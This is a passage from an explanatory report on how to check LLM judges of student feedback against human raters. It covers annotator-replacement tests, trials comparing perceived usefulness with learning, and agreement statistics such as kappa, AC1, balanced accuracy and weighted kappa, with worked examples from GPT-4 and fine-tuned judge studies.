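In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots' advice changes with the user's name, using LLM judges to score how technical and how helpful the advice was. Three people rated each of 198 answers. The judges' scores correlated with the average human score at 0.57 for technicality and 0.43 for helpfulness, while pairs of human raters correlated at only 0.34 and 0.15. The researchers note that averaging smooths out individual noise and probably explains why the judges' correlations were higher.

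By the formula, averaging would raise the raters' 0.34 to about 0.46 and their 0.15 to about 0.23. That explains roughly half of the judges' lead on technicality and a quarter on helpfulness. The judges may also have been steadier than a single rater, but luck could account for some of the remaining lead, because the researchers reported whichever judge model correlated best with the human ratings for each quality.

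*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also makes this uneven comparison. It compares its judges with the majority label of five experts and reports Cohen's kappa between 0.77 and 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts. A majority label is easier to match than one expert's labels, so this doesn't establish that the judges agreed with individual experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

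*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with three experts' average score and with each expert separately. It tested 54 models on scoring answers against a known correct answer, a task on which people agree well. The experts had rated 1,994 answers, and 36 models correlated with their average score at 0.80 or more. The researchers then calculated each model's kappa with each expert and compared it with the average kappa between experts, which was 0.80. Only 27 of the 36 models reached the top tier. Some of the other nine may have missed it because kappa, unlike correlation, penalises a judge that is consistently too lenient.

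### The alternative annotator test

Even after a fair comparison, the developer still has to decide how closely the judge must match the human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes or no answer on whether a judge can replace a human rater. For labels such as pass and fail, it works as follows.

1. Have at least three people and the judge rate the same random sample of messages.
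2. Leave out one rater. For each message, count how many of the remaining raters gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as the rater left out. The one with the higher count is the better match for that message, and equal counts are a tie.
3. Calculate the share of messages on which the judge matched better or tied, and the share on which the left-out rater matched better or tied.
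4. Subtract an allowance from the human's share, because the judge costs less. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained undergraduates, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced human share. If it is, the judge wins against that rater.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other rater, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

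For numerical scores, step 2 uses the distance from the remaining raters' scores instead of a count.

Suppose three teachers rate 100 messages, and we compare how well the judge and the first teacher each match the other two. The judge is the better match on 6 messages, the teacher is better on 12, and they tie on 82. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 88% and the teacher's is 94%. The allowance for experts is 20 points, so the judge's share has to exceed 74%, and it does (p < 0.001). The allowance for crowdworkers is 10 points, which raises the threshold to 84%, and the judge's share is not significantly above that (p = 0.17).

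The judge in this example counts as winning against a teacher even though the teacher was the better match twice as often. That may be a sensible trade when the teacher's time is expensive, but the result depends on the allowance the developer chooses. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models on ten datasets, almost every model passed with an allowance above 0.3 and almost all failed with one below 0.05. The developer should therefore fix and justify the allowance before seeing the results.

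Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters. Their test also works with two, but the result is less reliable because there is no consensus to compare anyone with. The t-test needs at least 30 messages, and the researchers advise 50 to 100. With an allowance of 0.1, judges that passed typically needed 100 to 150 messages.

Passing means only that the judge compares well with these particular raters. A judge can pass by outperforming careless raters, so the report must state how well the raters agreed. If they agreed poorly, Calderon and colleagues recommend using more messages and an allowance of at most 0.1. They also describe a version for a developer with only one trusted expert. The developer recruits less qualified raters and tests whether the judge or those raters better match the expert. Choosing weak raters makes this version easier to pass too.

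A useless judge can also pass the test when most messages deserve the same label. Suppose 10% of messages are bad and each of three raters mislabels 10% at random. A program that labels every message good without reading it would match the other raters better than the left-out rater does on about 7% of messages, match them worse on another 7%, and tie on the rest. On a sample of 100, it would almost certainly pass with the allowance for experts, although its specificity is zero. Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in ratings of news summaries. People gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and a small Mistral model passed on that criterion because it also gave mostly top scores. They offer a reweighted version of the test for skewed labels. Whichever version a developer uses, they should report sensitivity and specificity alongside the verdict.

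Each criterion also needs its own test. On a dataset of supportive replies to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine criteria. A single test of the combined ratings would have hidden this difference.

The original test requires the same people to rate every message, which is difficult when a course divides the work among many teaching assistants. *AltRA-Test*, by some of the same researchers, removes this requirement. Each message still needs at least three human ratings, but the raters can differ from message to message. The program repeatedly draws a new sample of messages and three ratings for each, calculates agreement, then replaces one rating per message with the judge's and recalculates. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of these rounds, agreement falls by less than a tenth of the gap between human agreement and 1. For example, if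 human agreement is 0.60, the gap is 0.40, so agreement may fall to about 0.56.

In simulations with known correct labels, this version made more correct decisions than the original, and about 100 items were usually enough. Real judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The researchers advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 the human ratings are so inconsistent that a judge answering at random can pass.

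### Do the raters know what helps students learn?

All of these comparisons take the human raters as the standard, but people may not be able to tell which feedback will work. The two annotators in the 2025 study by Scarlatos and colleagues also ranked the three replies at each point by how likely each was to lead the student to a correct answer. Their rankings were almost unrelated to each other, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

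Randomised trials that measure both opinions and learning provide a better test. Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, studied 459 upper secondary students writing argumentative essays in English as a foreign language. One group revised their essays with feedback from GPT-3.5, and the other received only a general instruction to revise. Chen and colleagues report in their review of such trials that the feedback group rated what they received as 1.19 standard deviations more useful, but their revisions were only 0.19 standard deviations better. On a new essay written without feedback, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

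The large gap in perceived usefulness is not surprising, since the other group was rating a generic instruction. Judging by the reported p-value of 0.259, the data on the new essay fit anything from a slight loss to a gain of about a third of a standard deviation, so they don't prove that the students learned nothing. The trial does show that a very large difference in students' opinions can go with a small difference in their work.

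Later trials had similar results. Pankiewicz and Baker (2025), whose trial Chen and colleagues also describe, gave programming students GPT-4o's explanations of compiler errors. Of the students who received them, 81% rated them very or extremely useful, but the group scored no higher than the control group on a later test without the explanations. They did finish the test faster, in 27 minutes instead of 33, so the explanations may have helped them in a way the scores didn't measure.

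In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) studied 885 college students training as tutors. Learners overwhelmingly rated the LLM's feedback as helpful, but those who could request it did not score significantly higher on the post-test than those who could not. After adjusting for keener learners requesting more feedback, the researchers found significant gains of 0.28 and 0.33 standard deviations in two of seven lessons.

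Learners do sometimes learn more from feedback they find more useful. In a trial by Kinder and colleagues (2025) with 269 trainee teachers, which is also in the review by Chen and colleagues, participants found individual feedback from GPT-4 more useful than a standard text written by experts. After the GPT-4 feedback, they justified their decisions on a new case slightly better, although the decisions were no more accurate.

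The most awkward result for feedback rubrics comes from Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*. They randomly assigned college students to one of two kinds of AI feedback on 13 practice tasks, and analysed results from 199 of them. The first kind explained the correct answer straight away. The second began with encouragement and hints, and gave the answer only if the student kept struggling. Students found the second kind more encouraging and more supportive of their independence, but learned significantly less from it.

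Many rubrics reward an encouraging tone and penalise revealing the answer. Teachers who applied such a rubric correctly would prefer the first layer of this feedback, and so would a judge that agreed with them perfectly. The finding doesn't show that hints are bad in general, because the participants were paid volunteers with an average age of 32, working through a short online lesson, and the two kinds of feedback differed in several ways at once. Perceived encouragement helped learning, but repeatedly resubmitting answers cancelled out the benefit. Still, a developer can't assume that higher rubric scores mean more learning.

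Immediate improvement is not a reliable measure of learning. In another trial that Chen and colleagues review, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 129 programming students GPT-4 feedback on half of their tasks and withdrew it for the rest. The students did better than a control group while they had the feedback, but almost all of the benefit disappeared when they lost it.

Course records are even harder to interpret. In *It's Complicated*, Mihaylova, Norouzi and Hellas (2026) found that students in a web development course who had received feedback earlier in the same part of the course were less likely to solve the final project. They state that their comparisons don't identify a causal effect. Struggling students may receive more feedback.

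Most of these trials compare learning with students' opinions, so they are weaker evidence about teachers' ratings. To test both the teachers' and the judge's ratings, a developer could randomly assign students to two feedback systems and have the teachers and the judge rate messages from each. The developer could then check whether students who used the higher-rated system do better on a later test without feedback. If the true difference were 0.13 standard deviations, as estimated for the new essay in the trial by Meyer and colleagues, the trial would need about 1,850 students to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few developers can run a trial of that size, so most will validate their judge against teachers, and they should describe the result as agreement with those teachers on that rubric.

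## Which statistic should express agreement?

Once people and the judge have rated the same messages, the developer has to choose a statistic to summarise how well the ratings match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges in medicine, lists nine that studies commonly report, including raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and several correlations. The choice matters because two statistics can give opposite impressions of the same ratings. When Koutcheme and colleagues compared GPT-4 with an expert on three criteria, the criterion with the highest raw agreement also had the lowest kappa.

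Their study is a good worked example because it reports enough figures to reconstruct the individual counts. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with stronger models, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current judge would do, but the calculations are the same for any judge.

### GPT-4's ratings of 150 messages

The help requests came from a beginners' course in the programming language Dart. The researchers used ten requests from each of the 15 exercises on which students most often asked for help. The three criteria for GPT-3.5's feedback were completeness (naming every issue in the student's program), perceptivity (naming at least one) and selectivity (naming only issues that exist).

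The researchers reported six statistics for each criterion. Precision is the share of the messages the judge passed that the expert also passed, and recall is another name for sensitivity. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall. Accuracy is the share of messages on which the judge and the expert agreed. The researchers treated precision and F0.5 as their main measures because a message that the judge wrongly passes could mislead a student.

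| | Completeness | Perceptivity | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F0.5 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Specificity is not among the six. To calculate it, we need the four cells.

### From four cells to accuracy and kappa

In the paper, the expert gave 82 passes and 68 fails, and the judge gave 113 passes and 37 fails. A precision of 0.70 means the expert also passed about 79 of the judge's 113 passes, and subtraction gives the other cells of the two-by-two table.

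| Completeness | Expert passes (82) | Expert fails (68) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes (113)** | 79 | 34 |
| **Judge fails (37)** | 3 | 34 |

This fits the printed counts most closely. It reproduces every published figure for completeness except recall, which comes to 0.96 instead of 0.95.

- Accuracy is (79 + 34) ÷ 150 = 0.75.
- Sensitivity is 79 ÷ 82 = 0.96.
- Specificity is 34 ÷ 68 = 0.50.

Kappa takes more steps, because it compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach:

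kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The expert passed 54.7% of the messages and the judge passed 75.3%. If they had rated independently at those rates, both would have passed 0.547 × 0.753 = 41.2% of messages and both would have failed 0.453 × 0.247 = 11.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 52.4%, and kappa is (0.753 − 0.524) ÷ (1 − 0.524) = 0.48. GPT-4's agreement with the expert was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

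The most worrying figure is the specificity. GPT-4 passed half of the messages that had missed at least one issue, and its accuracy of 75% does not show this. Of its 37 errors, 34 were messages it wrongly passed. A judge that wrongly passed 18 messages and wrongly failed 19 would have the same accuracy and almost the same kappa (0.50), but its specificity would be 74%.

### When nearly every message passes

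The counts for perceptivity need correcting first. The paper reports 127 passes and 23 fails for both the expert and the judge, which would make precision and recall equal, but the published values are 0.84 and 1.00. The paper's totals over all three criteria imply that the expert passed 123 messages. With that total, only one set of cell counts fits all six statistics.

| Perceptivity | Expert passes (123) | Expert fails (27) |
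|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes (146)** | 123 | 23 |
| **Judge fails (4)** | 0 | 4 |

The numbers printed as the judge's passes and fails are probably its agreements and disagreements with the expert, since 123 + 4 = 127. The same reading works for selectivity, with cells of 73, 39, 5 and 33 in the same order. If it also applies to completeness, the cells there are 78, 33, 4 and 35, which match every published figure and raise the specificity only from 50% to 51%.

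GPT-4 passed 23 of the 27 messages that identified no real issue, a specificity of 15%. Its accuracy of 0.85 looks good only because most messages deserved to pass, and a program that always answered yes would score 0.82. Kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement here is 0.82 × 0.973 + 0.18 × 0.027 = 0.80, and GPT-4 achieved only 22% of the possible improvement over it.

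However, kappa can also be low for a much better judge. Suppose a judge has the same sensitivity (95%) and specificity (60%) as the subtraction judge, and only the share of good messages changes.

| Share of messages that are good | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 88% | 0.59 |
| 95% | 93% | 0.44 |
| 98% | 94% | 0.27 |

When 98% of messages are good, this judge's kappa is close to GPT-4's 0.22 on perceptivity, even though it catches 60% of bad messages and GPT-4 caught 15%. A low kappa on a skewed criterion can therefore result from a judge missing most bad messages or from the skew itself, and only the specificity, the share of bad messages caught, can distinguish the two.

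### Is this a flaw in kappa?

Statisticians have long disagreed about which statistic to use. Two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa, a problem that Xie (2013) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with making well known in 1990. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) gives an example in which two raters both say yes for 118 of 125 people and disagree about the other seven. They agree 94% of the time, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers contrary to intuition.

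Gwet argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some of the cases. He proposes an alternative called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

AC1 = (observed agreement − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*), where *c* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

and *p* is the average of the two raters' pass rates. For perceptivity, *p* is 0.897 and *c* is 0.185, so AC1 is (0.847 − 0.185) ÷ 0.815 = 0.81. By this measure, perceptivity is GPT-4's best criterion, ahead of completeness (0.55) and selectivity (0.45). By kappa, it is the worst.

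In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa. Two raters whose ratings are unrelated will agree on 50% of cases if each passes 50%, and on 82% if each passes 90%. The same level of agreement is therefore less impressive when the ratings are skewed, so kappa should fall as skew increases, but AC1 rises. In their most extreme example, two raters each pass 90% of cases and never fail the same one. Their agreement of 80% is the lowest possible at those pass rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

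Vach and Gerke have the better case when the task is checking an LLM judge. On perceptivity, a program that passed every message without reading it would have an AC1 of 0.78, barely below GPT-4's 0.81, and a kappa of exactly 0. Gwet's derivation also assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is always right and that guesses are equally likely to be yes or no. Each rater's sensitivity and specificity would then be equal, but GPT-4's were 100% and 15%. AC1 can't account for the one-directional errors of a judge that passes almost everything.

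Recent studies of LLM judges disagree on whether to use kappa when ratings are unbalanced. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It instead reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, which for two categories is twice the raw agreement minus one. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), about chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, uses kappa because its researchers expected unbalanced ratings.

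Sometimes a sample has too few examples of one label for any statistic to help. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three experts rated 200 responses and agreed 99.0% of the time on one item, but their average kappa was 0.17. On that item, 99.3% of their ratings were the same label. The other label received only about four of the 600 ratings, too few to show whether the experts can recognise it.

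A simpler remedy is to report agreement on passes and fails separately. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) reports Cicchetti and Feinstein's point that researchers may want both figures. For perceptivity, agreement on passes is 2 × 123 ÷ (123 + 146) = 0.91, and agreement on fails is 2 × 4 ÷ (27 + 4) = 0.26. Sensitivity and specificity serve the same purpose and are easier to interpret when one set of ratings is the reference.

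A study should calculate all its agreement statistics on the same messages. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the main statistic. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that experts had compared, and found raw agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third. But with that level of chance agreement, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of 0.78, and they report about 0.48. Much of the gap probably arises because their raw agreement figure excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

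### Balanced accuracy for choosing between judges

A developer comparing several judges may still want one number for each. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity. GPT-4 scores (0.96 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.73 on completeness and 0.57 on perceptivity. A judge that passes every message scores 0.50. Unlike accuracy or kappa, this average doesn't depend on the share of good messages, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

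Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, contains the same information and is useful for comparing two systems. If the judge has the same error rates on both, the difference between their measured pass rates will be about J times the true difference. GPT-4's J on completeness is 0.46, so if one system's messages were complete 10 percentage points more often than another's, GPT-4's pass rates for the two would differ by about 4.6 points.

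Collot and colleagues are particularly critical of F1 because it leaves out the messages that both raters fail. GPT-4's results support this criticism, since its F1 was highest on perceptivity, where the model caught only 4 of the 27 bad messages.

In one published example, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses. Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Judge B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is also higher for judge B (0.42 against 0.38).

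The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. In 75% of cases, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked five models, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They did not simulate kappa, which they reject partly because a correction for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known. This argument is weaker for feedback, where the reference label is a teacher's opinion.

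Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. A judge that passes 95% of good messages and catches 55% of bad ones has the same score as one that passes 55% and catches 95%. Collot and colleagues therefore advise looking at the full table as well.

### Weighted kappa for ordered scores

On a scale from 0 to 2, giving a 2 to a message that deserves 0 is worse than giving it a 1, but ordinary kappa counts both simply as disagreements. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with its size:

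weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of *w* × *O*) ÷ (sum of *w* × *E*).

The sums run over all cells of the table. *O* is the number of messages in a cell, *E* is the number expected if people and the judge had rated independently, and *w* is the weight. With quadratic weights, the most common choice in automated scoring, *w* is the squared difference between the two scores. Here are invented scores for 100 messages on whether they conceal the answer.

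| | Judge: 0 | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People: 0** | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| **People: 1** | 0 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **People: 2** | 0 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| **Total** | 10 | 28 | 62 | 100 |

The scores differ by one point on 22 messages and by two points on 4, so the observed sum of squared differences is 22 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 38. The number expected by chance in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 100. For messages that people score 0 and the judge scores 2, this is 20 × 62 ÷ 100 = 12.4. Over the whole table, chance would produce 41.2 one-point and 17.4 two-point differences, for a sum of 41.2 × 1 + 17.4 × 4 = 110.8. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 38 ÷ 110.8 = 0.66.

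Ordinary kappa for the same table is 0.56. Linearly weighted kappa, which uses the difference between scores instead of its square, is 0.61. If a report gives "kappa" for ordered scores without naming the weights, readers can't compare it with other results. None of the three values shows that the judge gave a 1 or a 2 to half of the messages that people scored 0.

### Correlation ignores leniency

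Many studies of ordered scores report a correlation instead. Suppose people score five messages 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of 10, and the judge scores them 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.70 |
| Ordinary kappa | −0.09 |
| Mean signed difference | +2.0 |

A judge that scores everything exactly two points higher than the human raters still correlates perfectly with them. The formula for a correlation subtracts each rater's own average from that rater's scores, which removes any constant leniency. It then divides by each rater's own spread, so a judge that compresses its scores into a narrow range can also correlate perfectly. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

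The mean signed difference fills this gap. It is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, so a positive value means leniency. Weighted kappa is not a substitute, although it does respond to leniency. With quadratic weights, it equals

2 × covariance ÷ (variance of human scores + variance of judge scores + signed difference²).

Weighted kappa squares the difference between the judge's score and the human's, so a judge that is two points too harsh gets the same kappa as one that is two points too lenient. Random errors also lower kappa, and a developer can't tell from the value alone which problem the judge has. The distinction matters because subtracting a constant from the scores corrects a constant leniency but not random errors.

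The average signed difference can hide how a judge's error varies with the human score. In the table of 100 messages, the average is +0.22, but it is +0.70 for messages that people scored 0 and −0.08 for those they scored 2. The limits of the scale explain part of this, because a judge can only err upward from 0 and downward from 2. Still, the +0.70 matters more to a developer who wants to catch messages that reveal the answer.

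For pass/fail ratings, the signed difference is the judge's pass rate minus the human pass rate. In the study by Koutcheme and colleagues, GPT-4 was more lenient than the human raters on all three criteria, by 21 percentage points on completeness, 15 on perceptivity and 23 on selectivity.

### Labels and thresholds

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale published by Landis and Koch in 1977.

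| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| almost perfect | above 0.80 |
| substantial | above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| moderate | above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| fair | above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| slight | from 0 up to 0.20 |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but recommended the scale as a useful guideline. The labels don't show whether a judge is good enough for a particular job. For example, GPT-4's agreement on completeness was "moderate", but it passed half of the incomplete messages. Vach and Gerke warn against using the labels for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. GPT-4's agreement on perceptivity, for example, would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

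The label given to an overall kappa can also hide weak agreement on a single criterion. In the study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, the three judges' overall kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Automated scoring of essays and other written test answers has stricter conventions. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three widely used thresholds from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012):

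- The quadratic weighted kappa or the correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- The weighted kappa between machine and human should be less than 0.10 below the weighted kappa between two humans.
- The standardised mean difference, which is the signed difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, should be less than 0.15.

Using the whole set of thresholds is better than using any one alone. The judge that scored five messages two points too high passes on correlation but fails on standardised difference, which is about 0.9. The judge in the table of 100 messages fails on both weighted kappa, at 0.66, and standardised difference, at 0.22 ÷ 0.78 = 0.28.

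The figure of 0.70 is a convention based on the fact that, at this correlation, machine scores account for about half of the variance in human scores (0.70² = 0.49). It doesn't show that the remaining errors are harmless. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which machine scores complement human ones. A test score also combines many items, which reduces the effect of an error on any one of them. The item that Casabianca and colleagues studied made up less than 5% of the total possible score. When a student receives a misleading hint, there are no other items to reduce the effect of the error.

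Noisy human ratings also limit how high the weighted kappa can go, even for an excellent judge. Casabianca and colleagues explored a measure that avoids this limit, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error. It estimates how well the machine predicts the average score a response would receive from very many raters. The calculation removes the raters' noise and compares the machine's remaining error with the error from giving every response the overall average score.

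For the 100 messages, the mean squared difference between the judge's scores and the human scores is 0.38, and the variance of the human scores is 0.61. If a second set of ratings showed that two teachers' scores correlate at 0.70, rater noise would account for 30% of the variance, or 0.18, leaving a true variance of 0.43. The judge's error against the true scores would be 0.38 − 0.18 = 0.20, and the measure would be 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.54.

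The measure requires a second human rating for at least some messages, and it had no accepted threshold when Casabianca and colleagues began their study. It can also contradict the older statistics. On one test item in their study, it was only 0.25, although the weighted kappa was 0.86 and the standardised difference was 0.01.

### Statistics for the three uses of a judge

Each use of a judge depends on different errors, so the main statistics differ too. The last column uses GPT-4's ratings of completeness.

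| Use | Main statistics | GPT-4 on completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each message before release | Specificity, sensitivity and the share of passed messages that are bad | Passed 34 of 68 incomplete messages; 30% of the messages it passed were incomplete |
| Estimating how often feedback is good | Signed difference, with sensitivity and specificity | Pass rate of 75%, against the expert's 55% |
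| Ranking systems | Signed difference and Youden's J for each system separately | J of 0.46 on GPT-3.5's messages; unknown for other models |

To decide whether an LLM judge can check individual messages, the developer should set a minimum specificity in advance, and a minimum sensitivity if withholding good feedback would also do harm. Neither accuracy nor kappa is a safe basis for this decision. If the judge gives ordered scores, both minimums apply at the cut-off for sending a message. For each new feedback model, the developer should recalculate what share of the passed messages are bad.

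The signed difference between the judge's ratings and the human ratings matters most for estimating the share of good messages. Sensitivity and specificity show how far this difference would shift if the quality of the feedback changed. For average scores on an ordered scale, the signed difference at each score level shows the same thing.

To rank systems, a study needs these figures for each one. Koutcheme and colleagues then used GPT-4 to compare feedback from seven models. GPT-4 judged that 99% of its own messages met all three criteria, compared with 75% and 70% for two versions of Zephyr, a small open model. The expert had rated only GPT-3.5's messages, so we can't tell from the agreement figures whether GPT-4 was equally lenient towards the other models. The researchers warn that it probably favoured its own feedback.

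A correlation over messages from several systems can also be misleading. It can be high just because the judge scores a strong system above a weak one, even if it can't distinguish good messages from bad ones within either system. A developer should therefore calculate the correlation within each system, and compare the judge's average for each system with the human average. All of these figures need confidence intervals, which can be wide when a system has few rated messages.

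## How closely have LLM judges matched human raters of feedback?

LLM judges have agreed with human raters most on criteria that a reader can check against the text, such as whether a comment quotes the essay, and least on whether a comment diagnoses the student's problem and gives useful advice. This evidence comes from a handful of studies published in 2025 and 2026, and some of their headline figures look much weaker when compared with the score a judge could get without reading the feedback.

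### Computer science feedback on 16 dimensions

In *Dean of LLM Tutors*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested judges meant to screen feedback before students see it. To protect students' privacy, they had a language model write imitations of real assignments and submissions from a university's computer science courses. Eight models then each wrote 25 feedback messages, 200 in total, on submissions to 85 of the imitation assignments.

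The rubric has 16 dimensions in three groups. Six content dimensions, such as specificity and tone, are scored from 0 to 2. Seven yes/no labels show whether the message contains components such as a next step, most of them from Hattie and Timperley's review. The last three labels are for hallucinations, which are statements that contradict the student's work, the rest of the message or known facts.

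Three researchers labelled the messages. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) on 16 practice messages was 0.637 in the current version of the paper and 0.77 in the first. They then divided the remaining messages among themselves, so most messages have a reference label from only one of them. Qian and colleagues used 100 messages to fine-tune judges (train existing models further on labelled examples). That leaves 100 for testing, which fits the published accuracies.

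They prompted four OpenAI models to act as judges, with and without examples, and fine-tuned one of them, GPT-4.1. The table gives kappa.

| | Content | Components | Hallucinations | All 16 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judges (range) | −0.019 to 0.077 | 0.458 to 0.517 | 0.115 to 0.430 | 0.593 to 0.622 |
| GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 100 messages | 0.315 | 0.457 | 0.362 | 0.686 |
| Human coders on practice messages (average) | 0.485 | 0.464 | 0.704 | 0.655 |

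On content, the prompted judges did no better than chance. They matched the coders' scores on 59% to 66% of messages, while giving every message the most common score would have matched 67.5%. The fine-tuned judge matched 73.7%.

The fine-tuned judge's kappa for all 16 dimensions together is higher than its kappa for any of the three groups. This is possible because pooling the labels gives a judge credit for choosing the most common answer on each dimension. Suppose people say 90 of 100 messages have an encouraging tone and 10 of the 100 contain a hallucination. A program that labels every message as encouraging and free of hallucinations has a kappa of 0 on each dimension. Over the 200 pooled labels, it agrees with people 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so its kappa is 0.80.

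Qian and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned judge reached the level of human experts. Its overall accuracy was 79.8%, against an average of 78.3% for the coders, and its pooled kappa was also slightly higher. However, the coders had the higher kappa in all three groups, though only slightly for the components. The coders' figures also come from the practice messages and the judge's from the test set, so the comparison doesn't show how each would do on the same feedback.

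### Coders who could consult the judge

Among the prompted judges, o3 and o3-pro agreed most closely with the coders about hallucinations. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and Qian and colleagues recommend powerful reasoning models for this task. But the coders had consulted hallucination labels and explanations from o3 and o3-pro while they worked.

The published accuracy, kappa and F1 are enough to work out the counts. The coders checked 100 messages for three types of hallucination and answered yes 62 times and no 238 times.

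| Judge | Hallucinations caught (of 62) | False alarms (of 238) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with examples in the prompt | 6 | 1 |
| o4-mini, with examples | 6 | 4 |
| o3, with examples | 18 | 5 |
| o3-pro, with examples | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 100 messages | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 45 messages with explanations | 46 | 94 |

The coders agreed with o3-pro every time it flagged a hallucination. That could mean o3-pro was always right, or that the coders tended to accept its labels. The result for o4-mini makes the second explanation more plausible. It is also a reasoning model, but the coders did not consult its labels, and it caught no more hallucinations than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. However, o4-mini is weaker than o3 in other ways, which could also explain its result. Still, it would not be surprising if o3-pro's labels had influenced the coders, since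 a model's suggestions strongly changed people's labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

Even with this advantage, o3-pro missed 42 of the 62 hallucinations. Its true detection rate may be even lower, since the coders could have overlooked errors that neither model pointed out. Its accuracy of 86% is only 7 percentage points above the 79% that a judge would get on these labels by never flagging anything.

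### What 100 labelled messages can teach a judge

Qian and colleagues advise anyone deploying a judge to budget for a small, high-quality set of human labels instead of relying on prompts alone. Their results support this mainly for content, where prompts with examples made almost no difference but fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's kappa from about 0.01 to 0.315. After fine-tuning, kappa fell slightly for the feedback components and rose for hallucinations, though it stayed below o3-pro's for hallucinations.

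The accuracy might also be lower on a new course, because many of the test messages probably concerned assignments that also appeared in training. The 200 messages covered only 85 assignments, and the researchers balanced the training and test sets by feedback model.

Fine-tuning the judge on 45 messages with the coders' explanations made it worse. It then gave every message the same content score and raised 94 false alarms about hallucinations. A third judge, trained on both sets, caught 57 of the 62 hallucinations but raised 143 false alarms. Qian and colleagues suggest that the small number of examples and the changed output format may have hurt the model's performance.

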